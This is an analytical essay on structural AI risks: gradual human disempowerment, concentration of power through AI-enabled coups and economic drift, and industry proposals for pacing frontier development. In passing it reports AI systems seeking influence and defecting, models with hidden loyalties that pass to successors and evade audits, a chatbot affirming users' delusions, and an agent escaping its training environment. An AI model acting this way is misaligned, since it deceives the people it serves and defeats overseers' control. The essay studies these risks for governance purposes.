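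The arithmetic of the 1987 crash also applies here, with *k* as the further loss that each lost point of influence causes through politics and culture. If *k* is 0.8, an initial loss of one point grows to five. If public resistance reduces *k* to 0.3, it grows to only about 1.4. If *k* is 1 or more, the loss continues until no influence is left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that *k* is above zero, but they have no measurement that puts it near 1, and the danger depends heavily on how large *k* is.

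*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people who survive are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Dependence alone is not enough, since governments still regulate power companies even though modern cities cannot function without electricity. The case that disempowerment would be permanent is strongest if AI controls the means people would use to reverse course, such as the police, the courts and the news.

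### Earlier accounts

Christiano (2019) made a well-known earlier version of the claim that AI will pursue bad incentives more effectively. *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019, a month after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, predicted that machine learning would make it much easier to achieve goals that are easy to measure. Police could reduce the number of reported crimes, for instance, by suppressing complaints instead of preventing crime. Investors could own ever more valuable shares while their advisers manipulated them into thinking that their money was having an effect. People would correct such failures until the systems became too complex for human reasoning. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

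Christiano described what happens if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operator wants. The second half of *What failure looks like* is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves and may suddenly stop cooperating when people can no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. But Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control even without AI of that kind.

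Two years later Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, moved the emphasis from AI systems to the competition between their users. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes processes that continue no matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and that person catches up. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else can be easier than persuading one member to stay away.

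Critch's main example is the "production web". Companies buy software that makes better decisions than their managers do, and those that refuse fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing then find it quicker to trade with each other than with firms that wait for humans. Goods become cheap, so courts that judge companies by their prices see no harm to consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely placate them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down, and the companies use up the farmland and water that people need. The story ends the same way in other versions, where engineers lose their jobs before managers or banks automate instead of being bypassed.

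A third account, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes how smaller harms accumulate. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, contrasts it with scenarios in which one abrupt event decides everything. In this account, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights each weaken society a little, and together they leave it so fragile that a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

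| Account | What drives the loss | Must AI work against its operators' wishes? | Could one actor's restraint stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 | AI pursues goals that are easy to measure | Yes, because it cannot reliably pursue what people really want | No: a country that slows down falls behind |
| Critch, 2021 | Companies automate to keep up with competitors | Partly: the companies' learned objectives are opaque | No: other companies take over its role |
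| Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Many smaller harms weaken society | Not necessarily | Only some of the harms |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Institutions stop needing people | No | No: those who resist lose ground |

Kulveit and colleagues' main addition in 2025 was to explain why institutions have served people until now. Critch describes companies that escape human control, but a reader could still ask why elected governments would let them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that governments, too, would need their citizens less.

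### What conversations with chatbots show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large attempt to measure disempowerment in the use of AI. Its co-authors included Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the six people who wrote the 2025 paper. The team studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest, so no person had to read them.

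The researchers looked for signs that the AI might give users false beliefs, or that users might let it make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. In one severe pattern, the AI wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them, and users came back for the next message without learning to write their own. In another, it agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them.

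Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, though at 100 million conversations a day that would still mean 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe warning signs of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of conversations about software.

A warning sign indicates only potential harm, but Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some of these users regretted sending a message the AI had written for them. The true rates may be higher, because people who regret a decision seldom return to tell the chatbot.

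The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe warning signs became more common over the year, especially from about June. The cause is unclear. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or they may have sent in fewer complaints about basic mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the total.

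All of this comes from one company's product, and the team could not follow users from one conversation to the next. A more basic limit is that the study measures something different from what the 2025 paper predicts. Sharma and colleagues define a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs are false, or if their judgements or actions do not match their own values. By this measure, a manager who replaces 500 employees with AI is not disempowered if the manager is well informed and the decision matches their values, yet that decision is a step in the process Kulveit and colleagues fear. A user whom a chatbot misleads does count as disempowered, even if their employer needs its staff as much as ever.

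The two could be connected. Before AI competes with people by itself, teams of people and AI will compete with people working without AI. If the teams win because they are faster, but their human members increasingly approve whatever the AI suggests, important work could come to reflect human values less, even though a human signs every decision. This is a reasonable hypothesis given the study, but the study did not examine whether such teams win.

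Employment figures relate more directly to the economic claim, though the 2026 International AI Safety Report found only early signs of an effect on them. Job losses alone would not confirm the theory, because displaced workers may find other work and an economy can lose jobs for many reasons. A long fall in workers' share of income, together with a fall in their share of tax revenue, would be much stronger evidence, and the evidence would be stronger still if the government then became less responsive to its citizens.

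### Owners and voters

The most obvious reason to doubt gradual disempowerment is that people would still own the companies and have the vote. Shareholders today rarely understand their companies' daily operations, yet they receive the profits and can dismiss managers who waste them. If AI systems are honest and obedient, their owners should be able to do the same. Voters could tax the profits and share them out. People do not need to work to have influence, since politicians in many democracies already compete for retired people's votes.

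*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents operate through companies with human owners, and defends the proposal by pointing to that ownership. An owner would have a reason to stop an AI agent that began to spend the company's money on its own goals. The profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, and legal ownership at least determines where. The paper relies on political remedies for other kinds of disempowerment.

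Defenders of the theory can answer that owners are under pressure too. A chief executive who discovers that a profitable practice harms the public can close the department responsible, but competitors will continue the practice. The comparison with retired people is also incomplete, because their governments still depend on workers and need those workers to believe they will be looked after when they retire.

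The disagreement is about whether legal rights can outlast the bargaining power that helped win them. Norway's example suggests they can, at least for decades. Voters who secured a share of the income from AI while employers and governments still needed them would be in a much stronger position than voters who asked for it afterwards.

### AI as an adviser

AI systems that are aligned with their users might warn people about the drift and help them stop it. If an AI adviser understood politics and economics better than any human, it could explain to a government what would happen in twenty years, draft an international agreement and help each side check that the others were keeping it. Such help would directly weaken the mechanism of disempowerment, which depends on people failing to coordinate.

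Good advice to individual users does not ensure that they coordinate, however. A company that asks how to survive next year may get the honest answer that it should automate faster, and so may each of its competitors. Good advice on climate change has led governments to take some action over the decades, but less than their advisers recommended.

Users may not want the warning, either. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe signs of disempowerment. A separate model, which Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, also sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. Training an AI on such immediate reactions could make it worse at telling people what they would later be glad to have heard. A developer could train for long-term benefit instead, but that is harder to measure, a problem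 Christiano described in 2019.

### Power for a few people

Another objection is that most people would lose influence to other people, not to AI. If obedient AI does nearly all the work, whoever gives it orders becomes extremely powerful, so the likely result would be rule by a small group of shareholders or officials. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if this group lost it too, and it is not obvious why its members would give up wealth or authority they could keep.

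The same competition could also lead rulers to give up control. A ruler who insists on approving every military decision may lose to a rival who lets AI decide in seconds, so both may hand over more authority than they would like. This pressure lasts only while powerful rivals remain. A single dominant group could make decisions slowly and keep control. The argument that all humans would lose influence is therefore weaker than the argument that most would. To someone outside the ruling group, the two outcomes could look much the same for a long time, whether the group grew powerful gradually or seized power deliberately.

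### Resistance and conflict

The most detailed published criticism is by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, writing in August 2026. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both treat society as a passive recipient of technology. In Jedlička's view, they describe feedback that makes the loss worse, which raises *k* in the earlier formula, but hardly any that slows it down.

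People who lose their livelihoods often organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules protecting their work from AI. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled and may organise better than the Luddites did. Jedlička expects people whose income depends on AI to defend it, which could lead to open conflict between the two groups.

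According to the critique, countries might also follow different paths. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies. Either might slow or redirect automation in ways the United States would not. The expectation of very powerful AI could also cause a political upheaval before such AI exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

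These are good reasons to doubt a smooth, worldwide decline, but weaker reasons to expect people to keep their influence. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička notes that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect automated security forces to contain it. Differences between countries could speed up the process rather than slow it, if cautious countries fall behind and then copy the others. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before any eruption, and offers no method for predicting which path is most likely.

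### The connection with the 2019 article

Gradual disempowerment passes the 2019 test, because a single employer or country that refuses to automate only falls behind. The shared cause is competition in a world where machines can replace people, so the remedy also has to be shared. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* states that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company will not be enough.

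The theory is a detailed answer to the first of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two questions, about how AI might change the conditions under which people make decisions. It also resembles Dafoe's value erosion, since in both the winners are those who give up something people care about. Its new claim is that institutions have served people because people were useful to them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article mentioned that AI might make it more attractive to replace workers, but did not suggest that governments might then stop needing the public.

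Citations link the January 2025 paper to Zwetsloot and Dafoe indirectly. The paper quotes *TASRA* (2023), a classification of society-wide risks by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *TASRA* cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe in its first category, "diffusion of responsibility", which covers harm from automated processes for which nobody in particular is primarily responsible. In his 2021 post, Critch had also named their concept of structural risk as related work, but remarked that they paid little attention to the feedback that keeps such processes going.

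These dates complicate the claim that structural risk returned after 2024. Christiano wrote in 2019, Critch in 2021, and *TASRA* came out in June 2023, a month before the white paper on frontier regulation. *TASRA* retold the story of the production web and warned that audits of individual companies would not be enough to prevent harm from their interactions. Researchers thus kept working on the idea while policymakers concentrated on frontier models. The 2025 paper gave the idea a memorable name, a fuller explanation and a place at a major conference.

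The idea of gradual disempowerment gave policymakers little to enact. The summary of *Position* says that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. The result of the 2019 test could also change, because it depends on the number of actors. If one company or government came to control most of the world's AI, its decisions would matter enormously and would be a different reason to worry.

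## Concentration of power through AI

Power concentration occurs when a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over political or economic decisions. It can happen through seizure, when somebody deliberately takes control of a government or company, or through drift, when wealth and computing power build up in a few hands without anyone planning a takeover.

### Ordinary and extreme concentration

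Some people already have far more power than others, so researchers have to decide how much concentration is too much. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 introduction by Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, concerns a world where a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. The world is far from that today. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, about $680 billion a year, equal to 0.6 percent of world output. Even that figure overstates Walmart's economic weight, because much of the money goes to its suppliers.

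Hadshar distinguishes power concentration from gradual disempowerment, in which all humans could lose control. When power is concentrated, some humans always keep control, and they may have gained it suddenly. She adds that many scenarios would contain some of both.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) sets three conditions for calling a concentration of power extreme and AI-driven. AI must help one actor or a small group acquire power, they must use it to disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Many seizures of power do not meet the last condition. In the 1960s, for example, about 150 soldiers deposed Gabon's president, Léon M'Ba, but French troops restored him within days.

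AI could make concentrated power last longer. Dictators depend on generals and ministers who can turn against them, and a leader with loyal AI systems might not need such people. Dictators also die, but an AI system could keep enforcing their wishes afterward. Foreign rivals defeated Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a government that dominated the whole world would have no rivals.

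The condition that the powerful must use their power is debatable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said she would worry about a future in which people lived on state payments, even if everyone were comfortable, because they would have no leverage if the government changed its mind.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Anyone who wants to take over a country needs helpers, and helpers can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could do the helpers' work. Suppose that a plot needs 20 officials, and that each independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that all 20 agree is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. If obedient AI systems do 17 of the jobs, the plot needs only three people, and the chance rises to 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

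Real officials watch one another, so their choices are not independent. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups can succeed if the rest of the army believes they have already won. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Davidson and his co-authors predict that AI could make them possible there too, but this prediction can't be confirmed by studying past coups.

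Researchers have described three ways AI might concentrate power. In the most visible, a head of state has military or government AI trained to obey him personally. Such a system would carry out unlawful orders that a soldier could refuse. The remedy is to train these systems to follow the law and to ensure that no single official can change their instructions.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A company executive or a foreign spy might secretly train a system to serve their interests while it appears to work normally. If that system helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and a successor might eventually run part of an army. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but these are basic and easy to detect.

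A more sophisticated hidden loyalty might affect a model's behavior only in rare circumstances. If one test question in a million would reveal it, an auditor who asks 100,000 random questions has only about a 10 percent chance of finding it. Auditors can improve their odds by studying the training data and the model's internal workings, but a company may refuse them access. If one developer is far ahead of the rest, outsiders may also lack AI good enough to help them check its systems.

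A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion or hacking. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them. Hadshar suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when it is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and outside auditors.

Armed forces usually buy new technology slowly, which might give everyone time to notice the danger of a coup, but this is not a reliable defence. Hadshar said in the interview that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years, because the United States feared that Germany would build the bomb first. She worries that armies will adopt AI slowly and then suddenly fast, without having learned to vet it. A small automated force could also be enough for a coup if it convinced everyone else that resistance was useless. These arguments do not show that a coup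 is likely.

### Drift without a coup

Hadshar and Davidson disagree about how central coups are to the risk of concentrated power. Both take economic forces and the loss of reliable information seriously, but Hadshar gives them more weight. In one of her scenarios, the United States still holds elections and citizens can still vote, but the parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the best state payments, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

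Economies of scale in AI push towards concentration of power. By one estimate, training the model Grok 4 cost $480 million. That is $480 per person if a million people use the model, but $4.80 if 100 million do, so a large developer can charge less or spend more on its next model. Capable AI would also make it easier to turn wealth into work. A billionaire today has to find suitable people and persuade them to cooperate, and organisations become unwieldy as they grow. The owner of a capable AI system could instead run more copies of it, given enough chips.

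At the extreme, one country or company might outgrow the rest of the world. If it started with half of world output and grew by 30 percent a year while everyone else grew by 3 percent, it would have 99 percent after 20 years. No large economy has sustained such growth, and Hadshar adds that the leader would have to forgo some of the gains from trade and keep its technology from spreading.

As AI gradually replaces workers, the public loses the influence that its labour provides, and there are also fewer people who could refuse to cooperate with an abuse of power. Large undertakings have so far needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. If government departments and courts replace their staff with AI to save money, fewer people will be left to question an order or alert the press. This could happen without anyone planning to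 seize power, but it would make a later attempt easier.

The public might resist if it understood what was happening, but Hadshar fears that events will move too quickly, that companies and governments will hide what their AI can do, and that people will rely on AI advisers which favour the firms that built them. The evidence on biased advisers is mixed. In the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, a chatbot with hidden instructions barely changed its users' opinions. But the experiment did not test journalists or judges, who may matter more than the average user.

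### Who owns and who uses the chips

Market-share figures make claims about drift easier to check. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates this capacity from company accounts and other sources, attributes a share of that size to five companies, those three plus Meta and Oracle. It estimates that the five owned 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

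The three-company figure can be right only if Meta and Oracle together owned at most slightly more than 4 percent of AI computing. But Meta's main AI laboratory alone was using about 5 percent, most of it presumably owned by Meta. Ownership of AI computing is therefore concentrated, but less so than Stead and Hobbs state.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at roughly 25 percent and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

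Stead and Hobbs also report that Nvidia had 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors. A share by value can differ from a share of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, for instance, values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay and Google's at what Google pays its suppliers. Google's own chips supply almost a fifth of the world's AI computing power, so Nvidia must supply less than 83 percent.

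Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity used by five leading developers at the end of 2025. It measures capacity in H100 equivalents, a unit based on a common Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Central estimate | Likely range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 28 percent |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 26 percent |
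| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 19 percent |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 16 percent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 10 percent |

These five companies together used a little under a third of the world's AI computing power. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's share and adding up the results. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated. For these five, that number is 4.5, close to the maximum of 5 that equal shares would give.

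### Competition and open models

These figures support the most common objection to fears of concentration, that competition between AI companies spreads power. No developer had a clear lead in computing at the end of 2025, and customers could choose between several. Hadshar accepts that continued competition could give everyone access to better and better models. One company might still gain a lead quickly if it automated its research and used each generation of AI to build a better one, though she also accepts that this feedback might be weak.

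However, the competitors are less independent than they appear in the table. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Anthropic rents its computing mainly from Google and Amazon, and OpenAI from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google therefore supplies one of its main rivals. The industry as a whole can also gain power over everyone else even while its companies compete, for example if they all lobby against the same tax.

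Models that anyone can download spread power more widely. Hadshar doubts that they will close the gap, because she expects the best models to remain with companies or states. Even if an open model were equally good, someone with one chip could run only a few copies of it, while Google could run millions. Open models protect better against a company that wants to control who may use AI than against one that has the computing power to use much more of it.

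### Armies and governments

States have police, armies and the power to tax, and no AI company has an army. A government could inspect a company it feared, break it up or take over its data centres. This is a strong reason to doubt that a company could openly overpower a large state. The argument is weaker if the state's own forces depend on the company's AI, and it does not apply to a seizure of power by a head of state who already commands those forces.

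Most powerful people would also lose out if a tiny group took control, so they have good reason to prevent it. Hadshar sees this as a real reason for hope, but points out that companies are competing to build the most powerful AI first and that the United States openly seeks dominance in it. Each may prefer that nobody dominates but still try to get ahead in case somebody else does.

### Safeguards that backfire

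Some measures against concentration would make other dangers worse. Sharing powerful models widely could help someone build a biological weapon and more competitors join an AI race. A single developer would feel less pressure to neglect safety, but Hadshar doubts that this settles the matter, because the prospect of total victory could make the race to become that developer even more reckless. Other measures avoid this conflict, such as auditing an AI system for hidden loyalties, which protects against both people who tamper with the system and harmful goals it has acquired on its own.

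Other measures only move power from one group to another. In the interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar explains that government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to take over but gives officials more opportunity to abuse their position. Audits can have the same effect. A well-meaning company might have hidden a way to disable its systems if a government used them in a coup, and auditors would remove it. Publicity is also risky, since people who believe that others are about to seize power may try to do so first.

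### Culprits and conditions

An attempted coup is misuse by the 2019 test, because one person could prevent it by choosing differently. If an executive decides not to plant a hidden loyalty, for example, that plot does not happen. But sole control over a powerful AI system is a structural cause, because it gives the same opportunity to whoever holds the job next. Suppose that a new person takes such a job every year and that each has a 2 percent chance of attempting a coup. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one attempt is 33 percent. Making one of the 20 people completely trustworthy lowers it only to 32 percent. If every instruction instead needs the consent of two people who decide independently, the chance falls to 0.8 percent.

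Drift passes the test more easily, because a company that stops buying chips leaves the market to its rivals, and a department that keeps its human staff does not stop others from automating.

The two routes can also combine, as in a fictional scenario from the 80,000 Hours profile. The American government, fearing China, puts all AI development under one council, and a company called Apex obtains three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's AI advisers, which quietly favour Apex. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize control openly but do not need to. Rivalry between states led to the council's creation, and Apex deliberately abused it by supplying biased advisers.

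This research has therefore only partly revived the 2019 framing. *AI-Enabled Coups* returns the focus to people with bad intentions, but it also examines who commands AI systems and who has access to them well before a coup. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had recommended looking at such earlier causes. Hadshar's later work adds economic pressures that don't depend on anyone having bad intentions. When Qureshi asked whether bad actors were more worrying than structural forces, Hadshar agreed that they probably were, but said she was unsure how clear the distinction was.

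Stead and Hobbs combine the two approaches less smoothly. Their definition requires an actor who uses power against the majority, yet their examples include the loss of income as AI displaces workers, which could happen without any such actor. They thank Jess Whittlestone, who co-wrote the 2022 clarification of structural risk, for comments on their work. This connects them personally to the earlier research but is weak evidence that they share its theory. The field was still small in September 2025, when Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem and one public round of grants, worth $4 million.

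### Which laws could hold the safeguards

Rules for AI models can cover some of the proposed safeguards, particularly those against hidden loyalties. Most of the others concern who may give orders, own companies or see information.

| Safeguard | Main danger it addresses | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Secret control by a developer or spy | Rules for models |
| Security against tampering during development | Secret control by a developer or spy | Rules for models or companies |
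| Reports on capabilities and internal use | Exclusive access | Rules for models or companies |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Secrecy in companies and agencies | Employment law |
| Access to the best AI for legislatures and courts | Exclusive access by the executive | Constitutional law |
| Shared control over the instructions of military AI | Personal loyalty to a leader | Military and constitutional law |
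| Limits on mergers and exclusive supply contracts | Drift towards a few owners | Competition law |

The AI Act exempts military systems, in which personal loyalty to a leader would be most dangerous. Competition law also has a gap, because it allows a company to become dominant by selling a better product. Economies of scale could therefore concentrate the industry without anyone breaking the law.

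Training AI to follow the law also depends on institutions outside the model. If a president orders an AI system to postpone an election, the system's response should depend on whether the order is lawful, and a court should settle any dispute about that. A president who controlled the courts could get a ruling in favour of the order, and the system would then obey it.

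## Rules that change incentives

Many safeguards against concentrated power, such as shared control over military AI, have to bind institutions as well as developers. This raises a practical objection to regulating any structural risk: a law needs somebody to obey it, but no single person or company can remove the risk. Regulators have met this problem before. After the 1987 crash, for example, stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading for everyone at the same time.

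Governments and companies can change the conditions behind a structural risk in at least three ways. They can bind all competitors at once, so that a cautious company does not lose its place in the market. They can prepare society for AI that somebody will build anyway. They can make a particular person inside an organisation responsible for dangers that everyone would otherwise leave to someone else.

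### Slowing every developer at once

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026), including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they did not ask for a slowdown yet.

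Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier game between two AI companies that each gained 1 by skipping safety tests. A penalty of 2 was enough to stop them in that game because the regulator always caught offenders. If a regulator can miss offenders, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 1. A penalty of 2 therefore works only if the chance is above 50 percent, and a 20 percent chance requires a penalty above 5. This makes tools for checking on other developers as important as the promise to slow down.

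In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei may have several reasons for proposing a longer wait than Anthropic has adopted, but the difference is what one would expect if a company can accept more delay when its rivals have to wait too.

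Amodei also thinks companies can start a "Race to the Top" without a law. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then usually become more interested in the practices. This changes the companies' incentives, but the evidence is Amodei's own account. It is also easier for a company to copy a practice that attracts staff than one that delays its progress by months.

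On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they argued that shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from being left behind. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its training environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

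### Perplexity as a trigger

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text after pre-training. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would forbid scores below a certain value. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki explaining that OpenAI published its scores even though they show competitors where it stands. The article also quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to training compute as a measure because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

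Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores. But Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. A limit might push companies to do more of it. Ivanov estimates the size of this problem in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models overall. If that also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a year under the limit would still allow about six months of progress.

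Developers could also cheat a perplexity limit by building a capable model that predicts ordinary text badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, remark that it is surely possible to build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If such a model gave a probability of one in a billion to 1 percent of words and one in eight to the rest, its perplexity would rise from 8 to about 9.6, although it might be just as useful. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways of pacing AI, and could be one part of a larger system.

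Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's limit both take effect when a model reaches a certain level, but their purpose is to ease competition between companies, which is a structural cause of risk. A developer that knows its rivals face the same limit has less reason to hurry.

| Proposal | Trigger | What it would require | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | None yet | Government support for tools to pace AI development | The tools do not exist yet |
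| Amodei's plan, November | A much stronger model | A wait before the model helps build the next one | It needs an act of Congress |
| Altman and Brockman's limits, November | A capability limit, perhaps based on perplexity | Proof of safeguards before a developer passes the limit | No first limit, inspector or penalty |

### Regulatory capture and the Paris Call

Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the game, this amounts to a penalty of zero. In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

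David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The charge is most plausible for requirements with a fixed cost. If audits cost $50 million a year, they take 5 percent of a $1 billion budget but 0.1 percent of a $50 billion one. A capability limit has the opposite effect, because smaller rivals can catch up while the leader waits at the limit. An equal waiting period for every company leaves the gap between them about the same. Legislators could therefore reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers from the audits while keeping the limits for everyone.

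Congress may consider such a law soon. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the party's leaders want legislation but might face opposition from the White House. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic.

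An American law would still leave competition between countries. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security by 9 November 2026, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An agreement without them can spread good practice, but it gives signatories little assurance that their strongest rivals will slow down.

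### Preparing society for AI

Societal adaptation means reducing harm from AI without changing which AI systems exist or who can use them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) compare it to adapting to climate change rather than cutting emissions. To show how quickly other developers can catch up, they note that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price.

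They describe a chain of five steps that leads to harm: somebody develops an AI system, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Model rules act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into revealing secrets:

- **Avoidance** makes the dangerous use harder or more costly. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and the state can punish offenders.
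- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after a successful attempt. The company can keep false documents on its servers, so that a foreign buyer cannot tell which of the stolen designs are real.

The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. Suppose that 1,000 attempts a year succeed 10 percent of the time and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $100 million. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the damage from each success, the total falls to $12.5 million. These measures work whichever model the criminal uses, including one that nobody can withdraw.

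The chain fits misuse and accidents better than structural risk, because it starts with a particular dangerous use. When thousands of employers automate, no single use causes the harm. Even so, some adaptation changes incentives directly. Deposit insurance, for instance, gives a bank's customers less reason to join a run, even if they believe a false rumour. Bernardi and colleagues also mention compensating people who lose their jobs to AI, but like a token tax, this would not restore their bargaining power.

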